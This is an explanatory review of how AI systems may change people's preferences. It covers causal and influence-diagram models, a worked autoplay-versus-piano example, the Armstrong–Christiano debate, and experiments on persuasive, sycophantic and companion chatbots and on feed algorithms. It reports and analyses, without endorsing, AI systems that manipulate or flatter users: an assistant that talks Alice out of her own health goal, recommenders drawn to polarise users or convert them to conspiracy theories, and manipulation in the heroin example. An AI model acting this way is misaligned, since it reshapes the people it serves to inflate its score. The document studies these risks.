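# Modelling people whose preferences change in response to AI: causal models, counterfactuals and their limits

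## Causal models, counterfactuals and a worked example

An AI system that acts on a person's preferences may also change them. A music service affects what its listeners come to like, and a chatbot that someone consults every evening may affect what that person wants from a job or a marriage. Most work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, ignores this and treats a person's preferences as a fixed ranking that the system learns and then satisfies. A smaller literature uses tools from causal inference and decision theory to model preferences that change, whether on their own or because of what the AI does.

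A system told to satisfy people's preferences can give them what they want, or it can change what they want to something it can easily provide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than steady encouragement to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her, and she goes back to eating fast food without worrying. She is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the original request might be appalled.

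*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes at least two ways in which alignment methods assume fixed preferences. Developers may pick a set of values once and keep it as the target, or they may personalise a system and use whatever it currently infers about the user as the target. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect the evidence against this assumption from psychology and economics. People's wants shift with age, hunger, past choices and even the wording of a question. For example, the same medical treatment appeals more when people hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate. The formal models reduce a preference, written W, to the ranking or utility function by which a person evaluates outcomes at a given time.

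### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its causes and a noise term. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a small one for a system that recommends posts. D is the kind of post the system shows, political or apolitical. O is the user's opinion and U the user's clicks. Opinion depends on the posts, and clicks depend on both:

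O = f_O(D, ε_O)

U = f_U(D, O, ε_U)

The noise terms ε stand for everything the modeller left out, such as the user's upbringing or a bad night's sleep, and they are the only source of randomness. Once their values are set, the equations determine the opinions and clicks, so a probability distribution over the noise terms yields a distribution over opinions and clicks. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a modeller who thinks that clicking also changes opinions has to add the later opinion as a separate variable.

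An intervention, written do(D = d), replaces the equation for D with the constant d and leaves the other equations unchanged. Observing that D = d is different, because the observation also carries information about why D took that value. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with an invented medical case in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Doctors mostly give a drug to patients with a certain symptom, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease ever show. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40% would. The drug helps the resistant quarter of the population and harms everyone else, and survival is high among those who take it because most of them are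 resistant.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened under another action, given what did happen. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, sets out the three steps for computing a counterfactual in *Sufficient Causes* (2019).

1. Abduction: infer the noise terms, or at least update their probabilities, from what happened.
2. Action: replace the equation for the action with the alternative action.
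3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream, using the updated noise terms and the altered equation.

Only the first step separates a counterfactual from an ordinary intervention. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain in their survey *Causal Machine Learning* that an intervention draws the noise terms from their prior distribution, for the whole population, while a counterfactual draws them from the distribution updated on the evidence. The difference can be large, as in a game Pearl describes in which a player guesses the toss of a fair coin, winning a dollar if right and losing one if wrong. Heads and tails each win half the time, so no experiment will find a difference between the two guesses. But a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost, because the win reveals how the coin fell, which is the noise term in this example.

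The same steps applied to the invented patients give a more favourable view of the doctors, who were withholding the drug from the right people. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, and only about 11% of the untreated patients who survived would still have done so with it. No experiment could produce these figures directly, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues can compute them because they wrote the equations that determine the patients' outcomes, and no one has such equations for real people.

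### Decisions and utilities

To model an agent that pursues a goal, modellers use influence diagrams, which add two kinds of node to a causal graph. A decision node is a choice the agent makes, and a utility node is a quantity it tries to maximise. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws decisions as rectangles, utilities as octagons and all other variables, called chance nodes, as circles or rounded rectangles. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. An influence diagram is called a causal influence diagram if all its arrows stand for causal relationships.

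A decision node has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, possibly with some randomness. The policy serves as the node's equation and makes the diagram an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy maximises the expected total of the utility nodes.

In the recommender, D becomes the decision and U the utility. Posts then affect clicks along two paths. The direct path, D → U, exists because a given user finds some posts more tempting than others. The other path, D → O → U, passes through the user's opinion. The designers want the system to fit posts to the user's interests, not to show polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict. But the utility counts clicks from both paths equally, so the system can have an incentive to show polarising posts. In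 *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues derive criteria for identifying such incentives from the diagram.

### Two meanings of "endogenous"

Causal modellers and economists use the word "endogenous" differently. In a structural causal model, a variable is endogenous if the model computes it from other variables, and exogenous if factors outside the model determine it, as with the noise terms. Economists call a preference endogenous if the policy or institution under study affects it. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) surveys how markets and other economic institutions shape what people value. It traces the opposite assumption back to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to imagine men springing from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and owing nothing to one another.

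Suppose someone loses interest in the piano with age, whatever an AI assistant does. If a modeller writes an equation for this drift, the preference becomes endogenous in the causal sense, but an economist studying the assistant would still call the change exogenous. From here on, both words have the economists' meaning when applied to preferences. Exogenous preference change would occur whatever the AI does, while the course of endogenous (or action-dependent) preference change depends on what the AI does.

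The distinction matters for policy because, as Bowles argues, an analyst who overlooks a policy's effect on preferences can neither predict its consequences accurately nor evaluate them coherently. He also distinguishes changed preferences from changed behaviour. Someone who watches another episode only because it starts automatically and the remote control is across the room is responding to circumstances. Their preference has changed if the new preference also explains what they do in other settings, such as on holiday without the assistant. Bowles defines preferences more broadly than W, including habits, addictions and moral commitments, but the same test applies to W.

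### The worked example

An assistant fills people's free evenings. Each person has one of two preferences, u for piano practice or v for watching series. The assistant can book piano lessons, autoplay series or do nothing (∅). Doing nothing is the default policy, the reference behaviour for measuring the assistant's influence.

At the start, 90% of people hold u. By the time the assistant decides, 70% do. This drop of 20 percentage points is exogenous, because the assistant did not cause any of it. What happens next depends on the action, and people fall into three response types. A response type is a group of people who would all form the same preference as each other under any given action.

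| Response type | Share | After ∅ | After lessons | After autoplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds u under every action | 40% | u | u | u |
| Holds u unless autoplay intervenes | 30% | u | u | v |
| Holds v under every action | 30% | v | v | v |

Lessons change no one's preference. Autoplay changes the middle group's preference from u to v, and this part of the change is endogenous. The example is deliberately crude. It has only two preferences and leaves out people who come to love the piano by taking lessons.

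Its influence diagram has the same structure as the recommender's. The assistant's action A is the decision, the resulting preference W is a chance node, and the score S is the utility, with arrows A → W, A → S and W → S. The response type serves as the noise term in the equation for W.

That is enough to compute a counterfactual. Suppose the assistant autoplayed series for people picked at random, and one of them now holds v. How likely is it that this person would have held u if the assistant had done nothing? Abduction rules out the first type, whose members hold u even after autoplay. The other two types are equally large, so the person belongs to each with probability one half. If we replace autoplay with ∅ and recompute, a member of the second type would have held u and a member of the third would have held v, so the answer is 50%. The intervention do(∅) gives 70% instead, because it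 averages over everybody and doesn't take into account that this person holds v after autoplay. The preference the person would have had under the default policy is their counterfactual preference.

The random choice matters because, if the assistant had autoplayed only for people who already preferred series, its logs would show v in every case even though autoplay had changed nobody's preference.

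It remains to say what each action is worth. The numbers are stipulations, on a scale that u and v share.

| | Nothing (∅) | Lessons | Autoplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to u | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Worth to v | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Share holding u afterwards | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Share holding v afterwards | 30% | 30% | 60% |

The obvious way to score an action is to ask how satisfied people will be once it has had its effect. Call this the naive score. It judges each action by the preference that results from that same action:

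naive(a) = P(W = u | do(a)) × u(a) + P(W = v | do(a)) × v(a)

Here u(a) and v(a) are the worth of action a to someone who holds u or v. The three scores are:

- autoplay: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6
- lessons: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5
- nothing: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2

An assistant that maximises the naive score therefore autoplays series, which turns 30% of its users from pianists into viewers. Half of the six points come from those users, who now value the evening at 10 but would have valued it at 0 under their old preference. Converting pianists is not part of the objective, but it raises the score because viewers are easier to please. A different scoring rule, such as judging each action by the preference people would have held under ∅, removes that gain.

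Autoplay beats lessons only if its value under v is more than 7.5, since 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5. The result therefore depends on comparing the strength of a preference for series with the strength of a preference for the piano, and anyone who doubts that such comparisons make sense will also doubt the score. In practice, though, a system that counts clicks or hours makes the comparison anyway.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing recommender systems come close to this kind of scoring. Developers who train them by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) usually base the reward on clicks or other engagement, and each click comes from the person as they are at that moment, after any influence the system has already had. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that matching this training method to the formal objective requires some simplification. In their example, a system can show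 conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who at first hates them. The first exposure earns a reward of −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every exposure after that earns 100. If the system optimises over more than two steps, its best policy is to show Bob conspiracy theories every time.

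## Three ways to place preferences in a causal model

In the worked example, an arrow runs from the assistant's action to the person's preference. A modeller can also leave this arrow out and treat the preference as fixed or as drifting on its own. The three treatments differ only in what goes into the equation for W.

| Treatment | Equation | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | W = ε | No arrow into W; W → O(1), W → O(2), and so on |
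| Drifting | W(t+1) = f(W(t), ε(t)) | W(0) → W(1) → W(2), and so on |
| Action-dependent | W(t+1) = f(W(t), A(t), ε(t)) | The same chain, plus A(t) → W(t+1) |

O(1) and O(2) are observations of the person, such as clicks or answers, and A(t) is what the AI does at time t. In all three approaches, an observation depends on the person's preference at that moment and perhaps also on what the AI has just done.

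### Fixed preferences

If a person's preference is fixed, everything they do is evidence about a preference they already had. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, an algorithm infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that they act optimally or nearly so. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) turns this into a game between a human and a robot. The human's reward parameter θ is drawn at random at the start and only the human sees it, but both players receive the reward that θ determines. θ is static by definition, so neither player can change it.

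In one of their examples, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that took this as a strong preference for staples would make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The human does better to make one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples but shows the robot that the human values the two kinds almost equally. The value of θ stays fixed throughout the game while the robot updates its belief about it.

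Developers of chatbots usually make the same assumption. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) draw the causal graph behind the reward models used to train large language models in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. A person reads a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and assigns each response a hidden reward. The probability that they prefer y is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The reward function r is normally fixed, so a response can affect which label the person gives but not how they judge the next response.

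### Drifting preferences

Economists who study choice over time often model tastes as changing on their own. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) describes dynamic random utility, in which a person's utility for each option varies randomly from moment to moment. The person may know something about their future tastes that the analyst doesn't, but the probability law behind the variation is exogenous. Kanwal and Tran list related approaches, including political science models in which positions shift gradually and regime-switching models in which preferences jump.

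In recommender research, *MEMOIR* (2026) presents a recommender for users with drifting tastes and measures the drift in Amazon reviews. It compares successive periods by the change in the mix of product categories, the change in the user's average rating and the fraction of items new to that user. It concludes that changing preferences are the dominant pattern. But these measures can overstate changes in taste. Someone who buys a different crime novel every month may have the same taste all year, yet every purchase counts as new. Amazon's recommendations may also have caused some of the drift, and none of the measures accounts for them.

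### Action-dependent preferences

Other recommender models include the system's influence on users. The older ones assume that users consume whatever the system recommends and are always influenced by it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who can ignore some recommendations to protect their initial preferences.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates one such user, whose innate opinion is −1 and who keeps getting recommendations at +1. The opinion moves furthest when the user consumes them passively. Consuming less and less brings it back to −1, but the user eventually gets no benefit from the platform. The user does best with an adaptive version of that strategy, under which the opinion swings but ends each block of time within 0.1 of −1. These results depend on an equation for opinion change that the modellers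 wrote themselves. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) learns such an equation from users' behaviour instead, to predict before deployment how a recommender would shift their preferences. Only the behavioural predictions can be checked, because there is no ground truth for what people prefer.

The dynamic reward MDP of Carroll and colleagues generalises the action-dependent equation, in which the AI's action affects both the world and the person's reward function. Kanwal and Tran add a separate variable for the person's beliefs about the world and distinguish the algorithm's action from the design of the interface. In the worked example, the algorithm would choose the series, while the designers would decide whether to have an autoplay feature.

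### Telling drift from influence

The action affects preferences if P(W | do(a)) varies with a, as it does in the worked example, where autoplay lowers the share holding u from 70% to 40%. If the share were 40% after every action, the whole fall from the initial 90% would be drift.

As in the drug example, just observing who received which action can mislead. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask a chatbot about niche topics and get answers full of jargon, which they tend to prefer because of their work. From the logs, it would look as if reading jargon had taught people to like it. Assigning the answers at random would remove this false impression.

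Even a randomised comparison can miss preference changes that cancel out. If an action switched a tenth of all users from u to v and another tenth from v to u, P(W | do(a)) would stay the same although a fifth of users had changed their preference. The modeller can look for differences within subgroups, but may not find subgroups in which the changes don't cancel out.

The mix of preferences among users can also change because some users leave. *Stay or Stray* (2026) models a recommender whose users never change their preferences but use it less often when it serves them badly. The paper bases this on data from a commercial music service, where the rate at which users left was highly correlated with how well the service matched their preferences. Suppose autoplay converted nobody in the worked example, but drove away 50 of the 70 pianists in every 100 users. That would leave 20 pianists and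 30 viewers, so 60% of the remaining users would hold v, the same share as autoplay produces by conversion. To tell the two apart, the developers would have to track the users who left.

### Preferences a person is still discovering

A person's choices can also change because they are finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a set of slot machines, called arms, each of which pays out at its own fixed rate. The rates represent the person's true preferences, which the person doesn't know. In each round the person asks for an arm, a robot pulls that arm or another, and the person sees the payout. The robot sees only the requests, which change from round to round as they would if the person's tastes were drifting, even though the payout rates stay the same.

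If people knew their own preferences and only occasionally asked for the wrong arm, the robot could pull whichever arm they had requested most often. Its expected total loss, compared with always pulling the best arm, would stay finite however long the game lasted. Chan and colleagues prove that this rule can fail when the person always asks for the arm that has paid best so far. If a good arm pays badly at first, the person may stop asking for it. The robot then keeps pulling the other arm, so the person never sees the payouts that would change their mind.

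In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, one simulated person picked the arm with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. A robot trained to help this kind of learner raised the total reward by 2.13, while a robot trained on the mistaken assumption that the person already knew the best arm lowered it by 3.95. The same assumption left the person worse off than no help for four of five learning strategies, including a near-optimal one that no robot improved. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not learn in any of these ways.

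In a variant where the robot could either pull an arm itself or let the person choose, robots trained to help learners first tried all the arms, so that the person could find out what they liked. This complicates the test for influence, because the robot's actions change what the person asks for. A modeller who infers W from the requests will find that P(W | do(a)) varies with a, but one who identifies W with the payout rates will say that only the person's knowledge of their preferences has changed.

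Economists have a way to separate the two that doesn't require knowing the true rates. In *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, someone who is learning about a fixed utility ũ values each option at

u(s) = E[ũ | F(s)]

where F(s) is the information they have at time s. Valuations of this kind have no predictable trend. If people could foresee that they would value the piano less next month, they would already value it less today. A predictable decline in the average valuation therefore suggests that tastes are changing, or that people's beliefs are biased.

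The share of people who prefer an option is a poorer guide. Suppose everyone expects the piano to beat series by 1 point, and after trying both, 80% find that it wins by 2 while 20% find that it loses by 3. The average is still 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, but the share preferring the piano has dropped from 100% to 80% through learning alone. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) shows that an analyst can distinguish evolving tastes from gradual learning by following choices over time, but not by looking at choices from a single point in time. The analyst needs data on each person's history of choices and the events that affected their payoffs.

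### Can an AI manipulate a fixed preference?

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) argued that an AI can have a reason to manipulate people even if it cannot change the preference it is meant to satisfy. The title refers to inverse reinforcement learning and its cooperative version, and Armstrong complained that both leave the relationship between people's behaviour and their preferences largely unspecified. If the AI models the human as perfectly rational and can also predict and manipulate what they do, Armstrong argued, it could force the human to confirm that they have some preference that happens to be easy to satisfy.

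Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that in a sensible Bayesian model, preferences affect what the AI observes but are not affected by what it does. What people say is evidence about a preference that was fixed before the AI first acted. The AI can expect to learn from asking a question, but it can't expect the answer to move its beliefs in a particular direction, because the average of its possible later beliefs must equal its present belief. If the AI understands that it forced an answer, it won't treat the answer as evidence, and if it doesn't understand this, it won't foresee any benefit from forcing one.

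Another commenter, jessicata, gave a numerical example in which an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, worth 5 to them, and a 60% chance that they dislike it, worth −5. The AI also believes that people report their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have just taken heroin. Giving the drug has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the AI doesn't give it. To produce manipulation, jessicata had to imagine an AI with two inconsistent models, one for predicting what people say and another for interpreting it. The first correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will say they like it, while the second still treats the answer as 80% reliable. Hearing this answer would then raise the AI's estimate of the chance that the person likes heroin to 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, and the expected value of giving the drug to about 2.3. Christiano and jessicata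 both found this design strange, and Armstrong said it wasn't what he meant.

Armstrong replied that keeping preferences upstream is hard, and that most proposals for learning people's values fail to do it. Reward modelling, in which an agent learns from human feedback, illustrates this better than cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which fixes θ before anyone acts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws both as graphs. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an arrow runs straight from the human's hidden preferences to the reward. In reward modelling, the reward comes from a model trained on the human's feedback, which depends partly on what the agent has done. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a graphical rule: influencing a variable can be an instrumental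 goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. In reward modelling, the feedback lies on such a path, but the hidden preferences do not. Christiano's condition therefore has to hold for whatever the AI actually maximises, and it can fail even if the graph contains a fixed preference.

Armstrong also argued that a wrong model of human rationality brings the problem back. If someone at gunpoint reports being maximally happy, a sensible model implies that they are lying. A model in which humans are always rational implies that they really like being threatened in this way. If people ask for more heroin after an AI has forced it on them, the same model implies that they like heroin when it is forced on them. This can happen even when prediction and interpretation are consistent, because a single fixed preference fits everything the person does.

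The worked example shows that Armstrong is right about this. A modeller could say that the 30% of people who hold u unless autoplay intervenes have one fixed preference, which values an evening of lessons at 6 and an evening of autoplayed series at 10. No arrow runs into this preference, and it predicts their behaviour after either action. Autoplay then scores 6 and lessons 4.5, as under the naive score. Nobody's preference changes in this model, so the assistant has no incentive to change anyone's preference, but it still autoplays series.

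Christiano's argument rules out an incentive to bias the AI's beliefs. It doesn't guarantee that those beliefs are about what people really want, and he didn't claim it did. He thought it was very difficult to specify how observations relate to preferences, and he doubted that anyone would manage it. But he saw a bad model as a reason to look for a better one or to give up on models of this kind, and he pointed out that Armstrong's own proposals needed much the same ingredients. More data may not be enough to find a better model because, as jessicata noted, a person who likes apples behaves identically to one who only acts that way out of irrationality.

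### What the missing arrow costs

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, warn that once people have used an adaptive system for a while, it is impossible to know whether the system is doing a good job or has changed their preferences so that it appears to. "Impossible" is too strong if the developers can run a randomised comparison, but accurate for developers whose model has no arrow from A to W.

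Suppose the developers in the worked example autoplay series for everyone and then observe that 60% of users hold v. If they fit a model with fixed preferences, they will infer that 60% held v all along, although only 30% would have held v if the assistant had done nothing.

The error also leads the assistant to continue with whichever of the two options the developers try first, because that option will look like what their users wanted. With 60% of users at v, autoplay scores 6 in the model and lessons score 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3, so the assistant continues to autoplay. If the developers had started with lessons, the same model would have put 30% at v. Lessons would have scored 4.5 and autoplay 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the assistant would have continued to book lessons.

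A model with drift but no influence makes a different mistake. The share of people who hold u falls from 90% at the beginning to 40% after autoplay, and the model attributes the whole fall of 50 percentage points to the passage of time, when only 20 points would have happened without autoplay. Developers who relied on it would conclude that turning off autoplay would not have kept anyone at the piano.

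## What experiments show about AI changing what people want

The developers in the worked example wrongly left an arrow out of their model, but a modeller can also draw an arrow for an effect that doesn't exist. Only data from real people can show whether preferences drift on their own and whether AI changes them. Researchers look for drift by asking people the same questions several times. They test the arrow from A to W by randomly assigning people to different AI systems and comparing how their preferences change.

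### Change without AI

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

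On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their usual answer 34% to 38% of the time, so the answers were far from random. But the 6% to 20% also includes people who gave different answers within one session, which looks more like inconsistency than a change of preference.

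Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate the preferences behind them. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then divided people at the median, once by how steady their answers were and once by how steady their models were.

| Answers | Models | People | Over the sessions, they |
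|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | did the same, but began by using more features |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | kept changing how much weight they gave each feature |

When people's answers vary but the model of their preferences stays stable, the results look like a fixed preference reported with some noise. Changes in the model's weights look more like preference drift, though careless answering would also produce them. The researchers split the sample at the median, so the group sizes don't show how common each pattern is in general.

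Instability also made people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both counts than for people who were steady on both. For the unsteady group, a network trained on one session also became less accurate over time, and the decline was significant for three of the four sessions tested.

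The study therefore gives some evidence for the arrow from W(t) to W(t+1), at least for some people. It can't explain the drift, because people who come to rely on a single feature may be tired or may have worked out what matters to them, and their choices look the same either way. The survey may also have caused some of the change, because few people have settled views about kidney allocation, and someone who makes 60 such choices in a sitting may be forming a preference as they go.

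### What counts as a changed preference

Random assignment can show that an AI had an effect, but the effect may not be on W. Suppose an assistant talks a pianist into giving up. It may have changed a belief (whether they could ever play well), a stated attitude (how they rate piano lessons in a survey), an intention (whether to cancel next month) or their behaviour (whether they cancel today). None of these changes requires a switch from u to v. A pianist who values playing as much as ever, but now expects never to play well, will also rate lessons lower and cancel them.

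### Persuasion by chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

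Talking to an AI raised people's agreement with a proposal by about 14 points compared with the control chat. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and done paid preparation, raised it by 8.3 points. After practising against the same AI, they raised it by 9.7 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

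The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters' messages. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. This suggests that the conversations worked largely by changing beliefs. A person who hears 37 claims about a housing policy may change their mind about what the policy would do while still wanting the same things from housing policy. Agreement with a proposal is a stated attitude, so measuring it doesn't show whether a person's beliefs or preferences changed.

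Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months later and 2,782 of them rated the proposals again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Another of their experiments measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI, a professional fundraiser or a chatbot on an unrelated topic, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Participants who talked to it gave on average about 21 pence more than those who chatted about the unrelated topic, while those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

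Under Bowles's test, a changed preference should also explain what someone does in other settings. The researchers came close to running this test when they offered the same people a new donation decision about four and a half months later. By then, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect. People may have forgotten what they had heard about the charity, but the result is no evidence that they had become more generous.

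### Advice that flatters

Chatbots also influence people by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users excessively or flatter them. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those it endorsed rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those it disapproved of, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with invented conflicts, where people felt 1.5 to 2 points more in the right and 1 to 1.5 points less willing to make amends.

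The first outcome is a belief and the second is an intention, and the change in belief is enough to explain both. Someone who wants to apologise whenever they are at fault won't apologise if a chatbot convinces them that they did nothing wrong. Neither outcome measures how much someone cares about the other person, so these experiments show that beliefs changed, but not whether W did.

Cheng and colleagues also didn't include a neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The figures therefore compare endorsement with disapproval, and some of the gap may be because disapproval made people more willing to apologise. The effects were measured after a single exchange, so the results don't show whether people still felt they were in the right a week later.

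Participants rated the flattering chatbot's replies higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. This shows that they liked being agreed with, but most of them presumably did before the experiment, so the chatbot need not have created this preference.

### A month with a companion

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring preferences by asking people how much they wanted AI companionship in future. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it warm and eager for a relationship, or cold and formal, on a five-step scale from −1 to +1.

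By the end of the month, people with a warm chatbot wanted future AI companionship more than people with a cold one, by 5.83 points on a 100-point scale. This estimate adjusts for how much each person wanted it at the start. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference between the warm and cold chatbot groups.

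The difference in enjoyment, by contrast, shrank. People found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew in all groups, and fastest with the warm chatbots. A developer who inferred W from people's wish to come back would conclude that the warm chatbot had strengthened their preference for it, while one who relied on their ratings of the conversations would conclude that the preference had weakened.

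Even the wish for AI companionship may depend on a belief about AI. After a month of using a warm chatbot, people were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI is conscious and about 14 points more inclined to see their own chatbot as a friend than as a tool. Someone who has always wanted a sympathetic listener, and now thinks an AI can be one, has changed their belief about AI but not their preference about company.

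The behavioural evidence is mixed. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Moderately warm chatbots got the most goodbyes, but the average difference between warm and cold chatbots was not significant.

The month-long experiment also lacked a group without AI. It compared a warm chatbot with a cold one, but the worked example needs a comparison with no AI (∅). The warm chatbot may have made people want companionship more, or the cold one may have made them want it less. People did want more companionship after a month of conversations than people in the other study did after a single conversation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

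### Social media feeds

The algorithms that rank social media posts have influenced people for longer than chatbots have, and researchers can vary them on real platforms. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users in the summer of 2023 to spend seven weeks on either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Almost 5,000 people completed the experiment.

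Among users who had previously chosen the chronological feed, the algorithm made political opinions more conservative. It shifted their ranking of political issues by 0.11 standard deviations, made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and made them 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. It had no detectable effect on which party they identified with, or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

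Among users who already had the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one made no detectable difference to any of these attitudes. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had found the same. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that their result arose because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they switch feeds. But the two groups had chosen their own feeds before the experiment, so they may also differ in how easily a feed influences them.

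If the explanation is right, someone who has just stopped using a system does not hold the views they would have held if they had never used it. For example, the converted viewers would not become pianists again if autoplay were switched off. This difference matters for any method that compares an AI's influence with a default.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, left the platforms' algorithms in place but reordered, added or replaced posts. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension applied either one of five alternative rankings or the platform's own to what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The alternatives favoured, for example, posts that both parties might value and news from credible sources. Taken together, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree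 scale. The average gap in the US has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year for several decades, so the effect is equivalent to two and a half years of that trend. On the broader index of polarisation, the effect was only 0.03 standard deviations, and only two of the five rankings had a significant effect individually.

A shorter experiment found something similar. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used an extension to re-rank political posts on X. According to Stray and colleagues, moving polarising posts down the feed for ten days narrowed the gap by 2.1 degrees. Warmth towards a party is closer to a preference than an opinion about a criminal investigation is, but surveys still measure it by self-report. Stray and colleagues took their final survey while the extension was still running, so they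 did not test whether the effect would last once it stopped.

### The outcomes, sorted

| Kind of outcome | What changed | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Being in the right (Cheng and colleagues) | Straight after one exchange |
| | AI being conscious (Kirk and colleagues) | End of the four weeks |
| Stated attitude | Agreement with policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months later, much reduced |
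| | Political priorities and views (Gauthier and colleagues) | End of the seven weeks |
| | Feelings towards parties (Stray and colleagues) | While the new rankings ran |
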